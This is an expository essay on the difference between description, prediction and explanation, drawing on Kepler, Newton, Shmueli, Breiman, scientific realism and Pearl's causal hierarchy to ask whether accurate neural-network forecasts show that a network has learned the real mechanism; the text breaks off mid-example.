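# Does predictive success show that a complex model has learned the underlying mechanism?

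## What is the difference between describing, predicting and explaining?

A descriptive model summarises patterns in data that researchers have already collected. A predictive model forecasts new cases, and researchers judge it by how accurate those forecasts are. An explanatory model represents what produces the patterns, so researchers can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the system. One model may do all three, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others. This distinction has become important in practice since neural networks, computer models that learn from examples, began to predict the weather and the shapes of proteins with great accuracy. Researchers disagree about how much of the underlying physics or biology these networks have learned.

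### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

The standard illustration comes from astronomy. In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets far more accurately than anyone before him. A reader of his tables could look up where Mars had been on a given night and estimate from the entries where it would soon be. Johannes Kepler, who had worked with Brahe, replaced the lists with three laws. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus; the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times; and the square of the planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. With these laws and a few numbers for each planet, an astronomer can calculate its position on any date, including dates Brahe had not recorded.

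Isaac Newton, in 1687, derived the ellipses from a force. Any two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses and in inverse proportion to the square of the distance between them. Together with Newton's laws of motion this yields Kepler's laws, slightly corrected. The third becomes

T² = 4π²a³ / G(M + m),

where T is the period, a the mean distance, M the mass of the Sun, m the mass of the planet and G a constant. Kepler's version has no term for mass, so nobody can use it to work out what a heavier Sun would do. With Newton's the sum is easy: a planet at the Earth's distance from a star of twice the Sun's mass would complete its year in about 258 days. In the modern terms of *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), Newton's theory was a generative model, a set of rules that produces the motions. It also gave astronomers a use for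 errors. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, they inferred that an unseen body was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. The same reasoning misled them over Mercury, as *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) recounts: they postulated a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist, and the remedy turned out to be Einstein's new theory of gravity.

*Scientific Data Analysis for Class-Informatics in Computational Taxonomy* (2026) repeats the usual view that Kepler described how the planets move and Newton explained why. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) instead treats understanding as a matter of degree. Brahe had a little of it, Kepler had more because his forecasts followed systematically from a geometrical model, and Newton had more still, though he could not fully say why the force should follow an inverse square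 law. Carl Friedrich Gauss later supplied a reason, which is that a field spreading evenly from a point in three-dimensional space can be expected to weaken in that way. The two views differ partly over words, since Freeborn expressly sets causal mechanisms aside. Someone who asks what would happen if the masses changed will still class Kepler's laws as a description, even though they also predict extremely well.

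### Three kinds of modelling, two cultures

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) applied the distinction to statistics and found that researchers routinely confused its terms. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing. The rest of the field mostly fitted models to existing data to test causal theories. By "explaining" Shmueli means causal explanation, and she distinguishes the kinds of work as follows.

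| | Descriptive modelling | Predictive modelling | Explanatory modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A compact summary of the data | Accurate output for new cases | A test of a causal hypothesis |
| Choice of variables | Measured quantities whose association is of interest | Anything that goes with the outcome and is available when the forecast is due | Quantities that have a role in the causal theory |
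| Test of success | Fit to the data and to the population behind them | Error on new data | Match between statistical model and theory; strength of the relationship |

Her example of online auctions shows how the choice of variables depends on the aim. One explanatory study of 461 coin auctions on eBay examined what raises the final price. It excluded the number of bidders, although this very likely affects the price, because the bidders' own choices determine that number and including it would have distorted the other estimates. A forecaster working before the auction opens also leaves it out, because nobody knows it yet. Halfway through the auction, the forecaster includes the number of bidders so far because it improves the forecast, whatever its causal role.

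More surprisingly, a model that is false by construction can forecast better than the true one. The expected squared error of a forecast has three components:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is whatever no model could remove. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance from having to estimate its parameters on a limited sample. Explanatory modelling tries to get rid of bias; predictive modelling tries to make the total small, and will accept some bias in return for less variance. Suppose that an outcome really depends on two quantities, x₁ and x₂, with noise of variance σ². Dropping x₂ falsifies the model. By a result that Shmueli reports, it nonetheless improves the forecasts on average whenever

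σ² > β₂²S,

where β₂ is the true effect of x₂, and S is the variation in x₂ (as a sum of squares) that x₁ does not already account for. With σ² = 100, β₂ = 0.5 and S = 200, the right-hand side is 50 and the false model wins. Ten times as much data of the same kind raises S to 2,000 and the right-hand side to 500, and the true model wins. A contest of forecasts can therefore go to the less true model, most easily when the data are few and noisy. Shmueli accordingly treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions, on each of which any model has some position.

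Nine years earlier, Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) had divided the profession differently, into two cultures. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. Statisticians in the "data modelling" culture assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation, then estimate its parameters and check the fit. Statisticians in the "algorithmic modelling" culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that forecasts the outputs well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second. Neural networks belong to the second, which has since grown so much that a later commentary, *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, describes the boundary between the two as very blurry.

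Breiman claimed that the algorithmic modeling culture was better than the data modeling culture at both prediction and explanation. Part of his evidence came from records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression, a standard data model, was wrong about survival in 17.4% of cases, compared with 20.6% for predicting that every patient survived. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reduced the error to 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 had appeared important in the regression, but the forest identified 12 and 17 instead. Breiman concluded that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism. The example partly supports him, since a model that barely beats guesswork is weak evidence about the mechanism. But variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, so either could stand in for the other, and the forest's accuracy doesn't show which of them, if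 either, affects survival.

In a published reply to Breiman, David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. An example is predicting how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Cox thought such forecasts become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

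### Mechanisms and interventions

Cox's question is about an intervention, in which someone changes a variable from outside rather than just observing its value. The philosopher James Woodward based an account of causal explanation on interventions in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention does not affect Y by another route. On his account, an explanation lets us say how things would have gone if the causes had been different.

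*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) uses the textbook case of a falling barometer and an approaching storm to show that correlation is not enough for causal explanation. Someone who logs the barometer every morning for ten years will have a good predictive model of storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. The weather system that brings the storm also lowers the air pressure, which moves the needle. In the notation of causal inference, P(storm | low reading) is high, but P(storm | do(low reading)), the probability of a storm when someone forces the reading down, is no higher than on any other day.

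Someone can know what an intervention would do without knowing the mechanism. A driver may know that turning the key starts the car but know nothing about engines. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". For the storm, the entities include moist air and water droplets, the activities include rising, cooling and condensing, and the organisation is the arrangement in space and time that makes one activity lead to the next. Philosophers have not agreed on necessary and sufficient conditions for a mechanism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that most have avoided looking for them. Posner and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include physical laws. They write a mechanism as a pair, m = (V, f), where V is the entities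 with their properties and f is the activities by which these change. For the planets, V contains masses, positions and velocities, and f is gravitational attraction.

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) sorts models by how close they come to explaining a phenomenon. Some only reproduce the phenomenon. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce it, without showing that they do. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that really produce it. Descartes's proposal that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the Sun was a how-possibly model of their orbits, and it was wrong.

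Craver's example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built from experiments on the squid's giant axon. Their equations reproduced the impulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained it. The model became part of an explanation only as later researchers worked out the details of the mechanism, including the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane. By contrast, *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* argues that some models of object recognition and categorisation explain without describing a mechanism.

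### Training and testing a neural network

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that turns negative values into zero. Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that people generally choose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. Training favours a resemblance to the real mechanism only if that resemblance also lowers the error.

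Freeborn trained a small network, with two inner layers of 24 units each, on 262,144 points from an artificial landscape with a central peak and a crater. He had generated the landscape from a formula containing cosines and exponentials. The trained network approximated the landscape with flat facets that meet at their edges, and the network's own formula contains no cosines or exponentials.

Low error on the training examples proves little, because a large enough network can memorize the answers. Freeborn cites experiments in which networks perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, which measures error on data kept out of training, to check whether what the network learned carries over to new cases.

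How researchers divide their data affects what a test of prediction measures. In the 1970s Breiman worked on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. He split 30,000 compounds at random, 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and a decision tree reached 95% accuracy. For a project on smog in Los Angeles, he trained on five years of weather records and tested on the following two, and the ozone forecasts raised too many false alarms to be useful. A random split measures performance on more cases of the same kind, while a split by date also introduces some distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model is trained in and those it is used in.

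Neither arrangement tests the model under an intervention. The barometer model would pass a held-out test on thousands of new mornings but fail if somebody moved the needle. Models with similar scores can also differ in what they have learned. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same test error but each giving a different picture of the data.

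### Three separate questions

Disputes about what a network "has learned" often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the model contains the mechanism, meaning that something in its parameters and internal activity corresponds to the parts, activities and organisation of the real system and produces the forecasts. A computer program that steps Newton's equations forward in time contains the mechanism of planetary orbits in this sense, though few people would say it understands astronomy.

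Whether the model understands is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on how one defines understanding. Freeborn's deliberately minimal definition requires that a system have an internal model that tracks real regularities, that this model be stably linked to its target, and that it yield reliable predictions. A network could meet those conditions without representing any causal mechanism. If understanding requires conscious insight, even a perfect internal copy of the mechanism would not be enough.

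People can also come to understand something by using a model that does not contain the mechanism. A clockwork orrery has taught many children how the planets move, though its gears have nothing to do with gravity. Shmueli values predictive models in science because they can suggest new hypotheses and show how predictable a phenomenon is. A model can do both without containing the mechanism. Conversely, a network can contain the mechanism without helping people understand it, if the mechanism is in a form that nobody can read.

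The main question here is whether the model contains the mechanism. Planetary orbits are a hard case. Posner and colleagues cite networks that forecast orbits accurately but in which researchers found no Newtonian mechanics when they probed them.

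## Does a theory's predictive success show that it is true?

Philosophers of science argued about what accurate predictions prove long before anyone trained a neural network. They were discussing scientific theories, which people write down, so they could at least agree on what a theory claimed about the world. They still found several ways a theory can predict well and be wrong about what produces the phenomena.

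### One argument used at two times

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated explanation and prediction as the same argument used at different times. The argument deduces an event from general laws and statements of the particular conditions. These premises must be true and testable, and the conclusion must depend on the laws. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the column drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. Then the mercury warms and climbs, because it expands more than glass does. A person can use this argument to explain the drop after seeing it, or to predict it before dipping the thermometer. Philosophers came to call this view the symmetry thesis.

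A prediction from true laws need not explain anything, as a flagpole and its shadow show. The length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the Sun's angle above the horizon, so with the Sun at 45 degrees a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. Posner and colleagues note that either length can be calculated from the other, but only the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. Interventions reveal the difference. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by banking up the ground it falls on leaves the pole's height unchanged. A network trained on photographs of shadows could estimate the heights of flagpoles almost perfectly, but it would be inferring the cause from its effect.

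Michael Scriven argued against the symmetry thesis in 1959 that some events can be explained even though they could not have been predicted. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas, 2009) reports his conclusion that the task of evolutionary biology is to explain, not to predict. Suppose a flood drowns most of the animals in a valley and only those that can swim survive. A biologist can explain afterwards why swimmers are common there, but nobody could have predicted it without predicting the flood. In another of Scriven's cases, a mayor develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis. His untreated syphilis explains the paresis, since it is the only way to get it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor would have predicted that he wouldn't either.

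Hempel and Oppenheim had foreseen such cases and called these explanations incomplete. They wrote that saying a car overturned because a tyre burst leaves out the laws and most of the conditions, which is why nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. This reply is consistent, but it makes almost every explanation in biology and history incomplete. According to Douglas, most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s.

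### The miracle argument

Someone who gives up symmetry can still hold that accurate prediction is good evidence of truth. Hilary Putnam gave this view its best-known defence in 1975, when he called scientific realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Scientific realism is the view that our best theories are roughly true and that the things they postulate exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out the argument as follows. Scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena. Their approximate truth would straightforwardly explain this success, which would otherwise be a miracle. We should therefore accept that the theories are approximately true. For instance, if there were no electrons, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that engineers who assume they exist can build working electron microscopes.

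Bas van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the success of current theories is unsurprising, because scientists discard the theories that fail. Jarrett Leplin answered that selection explains why the theories we still have are successful, but not what makes any one of them succeed. He compared this to Wimbledon, where the qualifying rounds explain why only strong players reach the final, but not what makes a particular finalist strong.

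A difficulty about probabilities is harder to answer. Suppose that a true theory has a 90% chance of predicting successfully and a false one has a 10% chance. If only one theory in a hundred is true, then among 1,000 theories there are 10 true ones, of which 9 succeed, and 990 false ones, of which 99 succeed. A successful theory is then true in only 9 cases out of 108, or about 8%. A realist cannot simply assume that true theories are more common than this, since that is part of what is in dispute. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann showed that the argument does better if it starts from how often theories in a field succeed, which people can observe. Say that 30% of them do. With the same 90% and 10%, the share p of true theories must satisfy

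0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3,

so p is 0.25, and a successful theory is true with a probability of 0.225/0.3, or 75%. Everything here depends on the assumption that false theories seldom succeed.

### Successful theories that were false

Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) disputed the assumption that a successful theory is true. It listed once-successful theories that scientists now regard as false, including the humours of early medicine, phlogiston, the vital forces of physiology, caloric (heat as a fluid) and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Realists have rejected some of these examples, humoral medicine in particular, because the theories made few predictions and those were vague. Caloric is harder to dismiss. Newton's calculation of the speed of sound in air was about 15% too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought of heat as a fluid, corrected it by allowing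 for the heat released when a sound wave compresses the air, and physicists still use his correction.

The astronomy of Claudius Ptolemy, from the second century, is the most familiar example of the kind. Each planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle with the Earth near its middle. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, use the epicycles to warn brain scientists that accurate predictions can come from a false theory. In modern notation the planet's position at time t is

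z(t) = R₁e^(iω₁t) + R₂e^(iω₂t) + …,

with one term for each circle, where R gives the circle's radius and starting angle and ω its rate of turning. By adding enough circles, an astronomer can trace almost any closed path, including a square one. If the planets had moved in squares, more epicycles would have fitted those as well, so the fit alone is weak evidence about how planets move. Freeborn makes the same point about neural networks, which he describes as highly elaborate curve fitters, with a remark attributed to John von Neumann: with four adjustable numbers he could fit an elephant, and with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk.

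Ptolemy used few circles, and his epicycle for Mars had a physical basis. The motion of Mars that we see combines its orbit around the Sun with the Earth's. Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to the orbit of Mars and his epicycle to that of the Earth, which is why the epicycle keeps in step with the Sun. He had captured a real relation but misidentified what produced it. More planetary positions of the kind he had fitted would not have exposed the mistake. Galileo found a different kind of evidence in 1610, when he saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus is always closer to us than the Sun is, so it could never look full.

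John Worrall, in *Structural Realism* (1989), argued that realists can accept Laudan's history if they claim less. What survives a change of theory, he said, is structure, meaning the relations between quantities that the equations express. His example is Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who worked out in the 1820s how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light vibrating at right angles to the plane in which the rays lie, the ratio of the reflected to the incoming amplitude is

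−sin(i − r)/sin(i + r),

where i and r are the angles that the incoming and the refracted ray make with the perpendicular. Fresnel pictured light as a vibration in an elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell later described it as a pattern of changing electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually dropped the ether altogether. Fresnel's equation came through all this unaltered. Physicists before and after Maxwell would have calculated that ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that strikes it head on.

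Few equations carry over into the next theory intact, as Fresnel's did; more often the old equation is an approximation to the new one. It is also much easier to tell which part of a theory was worth keeping once its successor is known. Worrall's retreat to structure still matters for the question of mechanism. Fresnel had the right relation between the angles and the amount of reflected light, but he was wrong about the parts and activities that produce the reflection. If predictive success supports only claims about structure, then a long run of accurate forecasts is evidence that a network has some relations right, but it leaves open whether the network contains the mechanism.

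### New facts and old ones

Realists also answer Laudan by setting a stricter standard for success. They argue that almost anyone can fit known facts, and that a theory earns real credit by predicting new ones. Fresnel had such a success too. Siméon Poisson, who doubted the wave theory, deduced from it that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. He thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The survey *State of the field* appeals to our reaction to a scientist who fits her theory to existing data and then pretends to have predicted them. We think she is cheating, and a natural explanation is that a real prediction would have supported her theory more.

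William Whewell and John Stuart Mill argued in the 1840s about whether predicting new facts gives a theory extra support, and philosophers still disagree about what "new" means. For Imre Lakatos, a fact was new if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. Elie Zahar objected that the date of discovery does not matter, and proposed that a fact is new if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. On Zahar's definition, the odd drift of Mercury's orbit could support general relativity as a new fact because Einstein did not tune the theory to produce it, even though astronomers had known about the drift for half a century.

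Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), traced the advantage of prediction to the risk of overfitting, which means fitting a model to the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Suppose a scientist has twenty noisy measurements of quantities that lie along a straight line. A curve with twenty adjustable coefficients can pass through every point but be badly wrong everywhere else. If a theory correctly predicts a twenty-first measurement, the scientist has probably avoided overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, meaning the fitting of data already in hand, is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting. One guard is the Akaike criterion, discussed in *Model Selection*, which subtracts a penalty from a model's fit for every adjustable parameter. On this view, a successful prediction is a sign that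 the scientist worked carefully. This sign is most useful to outsiders. As Dellsén points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (2025), they may not know whether a theorist had the data beforehand.

Douglas goes further and ties explanation back to prediction, though she does not want to revive the symmetry thesis. She proposes that an explanation is a tool for thinking up new predictions and that we should judge its strength by how well it does this. She considers an explanation that yields no new predictions scientifically suspect, because nothing then constrains the imagination. Hempel and Oppenheim made a similar point in 1948, in a paragraph about the "potential predictive force" of explanations. Douglas found that Hempel left that paragraph out when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

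Cleland, in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, disagrees with Douglas. She finds that geologists and others who study the past often accept a hypothesis without any successful prediction, and that the predictions they do make are usually too vague to settle much. Part of the disagreement comes from Douglas's broad use of "prediction", which covers traces of the past that nobody has yet found. The hypothesis that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs implied a crater of the right age, which is a prediction in Douglas's sense. But it did not specify where the crater was or whether it had survived, so failing to find one would have been only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

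### Does a held-out test count as a new fact?

A held-out test guards against overfitting, the fault that worried Hitchcock and Sober, because the test cases are new facts in the sense that nobody used them to set the network's parameters.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that a correct answer on an unseen case from the same source as the training data is not a prediction in the philosophers' sense. Training, they argue, selects a network for how it handles the patterns in that data, and the unseen case contains those same patterns, so they class the success as accommodation. A correct answer on a case that shared no pattern with the training data would be a pure prediction, but it could only be luck. If the case shared some of the patterns, a correct answer would be part prediction and part accommodation.

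They illustrate this with a small image network trained on patches of microscope slides from one Dutch hospital to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They measured success by the chance that the network gives a random cancerous patch a higher score than a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for pure guesswork. The result was 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from another hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. The second test is more informative, because a network that relied on quirks of the training hospital's slides could have done just as well on the first.

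Pizzochero and Ratti then measured how unfamiliar each new patch was by comparing the internal activity it caused in the network with the activity caused by the ten most similar training patches. A score of 0 means the patch was identical to them, and 1 means it had nothing in common with them. Among patches from the other hospital, the median was 0.11 for those the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. They repeated this with ESM-2, a network with 650 million parameters trained on protein sequences. They hid 15% of the amino acids in each of 300 proteins added to a public database about five years after the network was trained, and had it predict them. The median for its 5,583 correct predictions was 0.17. Both networks succeeded mainly on cases that resembled their training data.

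A weakness of this measure is that it depends on which differences the network detects. A patch can score as familiar because it looks like the training patches or because the network doesn't detect how it differs from them. Correctly classified patches from the two hospitals scored almost the same, possibly because the network had learned to be insensitive to staining, which would be desirable.

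Another objection is that the argument seems to reduce Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight to an accommodation, because the same gravity shaped the older data. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein also chose his theory to satisfy principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, whereas the usual network architectures build in almost no assumptions about what they model.

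The errors that a held-out success rules out matter more than whether it counts as a prediction. It rules out memorisation and most overfitting, but a model can still succeed by using a shortcut that works throughout the source of the data. If that source is one hospital, testing at another rules out shortcuts that fail there, but not those that work at both.

### How a false model can forecast better

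Putnam's argument also takes for granted that truth helps prediction. It usually does, but Shmueli's formula for expected error lets a false model win, and deriving the formula shows why. Suppose that an outcome is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relation and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Fitting a model to a random training sample gives a forecast g(x). Another sample would have given a slightly different forecast, so let m(x) be the average over all possible samples. The error on a new case then has three parts:

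y − g = ε + (f − m) + (m − g).

Now square both sides and take the average. The products of different parts disappear, because ε averages zero and is independent of the training sample, m − g averages zero by the definition of m, and f − m is a fixed number for any given x. What remains is

E[(y − g)²] = σ² + (f − m)² + E[(g − m)²],

which is noise plus squared bias plus variance.

A false model can forecast better than a true one when the sample is small. Suppose there are 50 observations, a noise variance of σ² = 1 and two uncorrelated predictors, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true effect of x₂ is 0.1. A model that leaves out x₂ is false, and its forecasts are off by 0.1x₂, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. A model that includes x₂ has the right form but has to estimate the effect from the sample. The variance of that estimate is about σ²/n = 1/50,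 which adds about 0.02. The rest of the error is practically the same for both, so the false model forecasts better until the sample reaches about 100 observations.

The false model would mislead anyone who wanted to change the outcome by changing x₂, because it implies that this would have no effect. With 50 observations, however, the true model is also a poor guide, because the estimated effect would have the wrong sign about one time in four.

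Del Giudice (2024) uses the term "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy" for cases where researchers use a model tuned for prediction to explain something and ignore such trade-offs. He notes that these models are often deliberately biased and unrealistic, to prevent overfitting. The trade-off is less simple for large neural networks than in the example. Freeborn describes "double descent", in which the error on new data falls as networks get bigger, rises around the size at which they can just fit every training example, and then falls again. The formula still holds, but the number of parameters is no longer a reliable guide to the variance.

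### The miracle argument for neural networks

In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) adapt Putnam's argument to AI, using the weather network GraphCast as their example. They claim that a network's predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations" inside it, which would be representations if they were also about something. They deliberately weakened this claim from an earlier version, in which they referred to representations outright. Applying the notion of representation to networks is also contested. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that generic networks built with few theoretical constraints do not meet the conditions for scientific representation.

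Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, saw the same successes as a threat to realism. If a device with no theory of its subject can predict as well as a theory does, perhaps truth was never needed to explain predictive success. Pizzochero and Ratti object that networks hardly ever make novel predictions in the strict sense, and that if success under distribution shift counts as novel prediction, training already explains it and no miracle remains. Leplin's point about Wimbledon applies to their second objection. Training explains how engineers came to have a network that works, but not what in the network makes it work on slides from a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

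Applied to mechanisms, and with the gaps filled, the argument runs as follows:

1. The network forecasts correctly under many distribution shifts and interventions, chosen so that the known shortcuts would fail.
2. A network that contained the mechanism would probably do this.
3. A network that did not contain it would very probably fail.
4. Among networks trained in this way, those that contain the mechanism are not extremely rare.
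5. So this network probably contains the mechanism.

Passing a test is strong evidence that a network contains the mechanism only if networks without it would probably fail. Suppose that a quarter of the networks contain the mechanism and that 90% of those pass a given test. If 80% of the others pass too, as they might with an ordinary held-out test, a pass raises the probability that a network contains the mechanism from 25% to only 27%. If only 10% of the others pass, as they might with a harder test, a pass raises it to 75%. Researchers therefore need evidence about how networks without the mechanism perform, as well as about the network they are studying. They can get some by training models that rely on shortcuts and checking whether these fail.

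Researchers also need evidence that a network containing the mechanism would pass the test, because a model of the right form can predict less accurately than a simpler false one when the data are few and noisy. The proportion of networks that contain the mechanism is the hardest figure to obtain, because researchers can count these networks only where they already know the rules that generate the data and can recognise those rules inside a network. For most natural systems, they would have to guess the proportion.

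## Can data alone fix the mechanism?

Statisticians call a mechanism identifiable when the data, together with the stated assumptions, rule out every other candidate. Nobody would then have to guess how many networks contain the mechanism. Observations alone almost never achieve this, however many there are, and an example with two variables shows why.

### Different systems, same data

Consider a system in which X causes Y. X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and

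Y = 0.8X + ε,

where ε is normal noise, independent of X, with mean 0 and variance 0.36. In a second system Y causes X. Now Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + ε, with the noise independent of Y.

In the first system the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. The same calculation for the second system gives X a variance of 1 and the same covariance. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so the two systems produce the same distribution of pairs. A network trained on either would learn to predict Y as 0.8X, with an expected squared error of 0.36 on held-out data from either system. Collecting more pairs would not show which system produced them.

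Someone who can set X to 2 can quickly tell which system they have. Y will then average 1.6 in the first system, but its average will stay at 0 in the second, where setting X has no effect on Y. Twenty-five trials are plenty, because the average of 25 values of Y has a standard error of at most 0.2. The network would predict 1.6 in both systems, which is badly wrong for the second.

In a third system that also fits, a hidden variable Z with variance 1 drives both X and Y, each equal to √0.8 times Z plus its own noise of variance 0.2. The variances of X and Y are again 1 and their covariance is 0.8, but now forcing X or Y does nothing to the other. If X always comes before Y, that rules out the second system but not this one, which has the same structure as the barometer and the storm. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) give the example of students who spend the least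 time on problem sets and get the highest grades. Able students probably need less time, and more records of the same kind would not show whether a struggling student should spend less. They argue that expert knowledge about which causes are plausible would help, as would a different kind of data, such as data from an experiment.

Assumptions about the form of the mechanism can also help. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu et al., 2006) showed that the direction of a linear causal relation can be inferred from the data if the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes. Suppose that X and the noise are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y is their sum. Errors in predicting Y from X have the same spread at every value of X, but errors in predicting X from Y almost vanish when Y is close to 2, because X must then be close to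 1. If we assume that the noise is independent of the cause, we can infer that X is the cause. *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer et al., 2008) extended the idea to most non-linear relations. Both methods need assumptions in addition to the observations, and may infer the wrong direction if those assumptions are false.

### The causal hierarchy

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result. It represents a mechanism as a structural causal model, which has background variables with a probability distribution, and one function for each remaining variable that computes its value from its causes. In the paper's first example, a player rolls two dice and an observer sees only their sum and difference. The dice are the background variables, and addition and subtraction are the functions.

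Every such model answers questions of three kinds, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged in layers:

| Layer | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

By the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer almost never settles every question in the layer above. Here "almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible structural causal models, just as a dart has zero probability of landing on one exact point of the board. For the first two layers, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the distribution of the observations never determines the results of all interventions without further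 assumptions.

Two models with different mechanisms can exactly reproduce any joint distribution of two correlated variables, X and Y. In one, a hidden variable picks a pair (x, y) from the distribution and sets X and Y accordingly, so intervening on X does not affect Y. The other draws x first and then draws y from P(y | x), so intervening on X changes Y.

Experiments leave a similar gap between the second layer and the third. Suppose half the patients in a drug trial recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A randomised trial of any size gives the same result either way. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second.

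A held-out test belongs to the first layer, so by the theorem even a perfect score on unlimited data can't settle what would happen under an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". Scientists can draw causal conclusions from observations, but only by combining them with some causal knowledge.

### Learning needs assumptions

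Forecasting itself also depends on assumptions. In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible relation between inputs and outputs, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a panel has three switches and a lamp, and a learner has seen whether the lamp lights in six of the eight possible settings. Four rules fit these observations, one for each possible pair of results in the last two settings. Whatever the learner forecasts for those two, it will get one right on average across the four rules, so a careful statistician would do no better than someone tossing a coin.

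The theorem gives every rule equal weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern, but there is no evidence that all rules are equally likely in nature. When a method succeeds on new cases, its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some patterns to others that fit the data equally well, must suit the system. But a bias that favours patterns that forecast well does not necessarily favour the true mechanism. In the two-variable example, the forecasts are the same whichever way the arrow points.

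The problem is harder when nobody knows what the variables are. Posner and colleagues point out that methods for discovering causes usually start from a fixed list of variables, whereas scientists often start from images or raw measurements and have to find the variables first. One proposed approach is to have a network look, without labels, for a few independent factors that account for the variation in the data. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the method.

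Suppose that pictures vary in two hidden factors, size s and brightness b, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new quantities,

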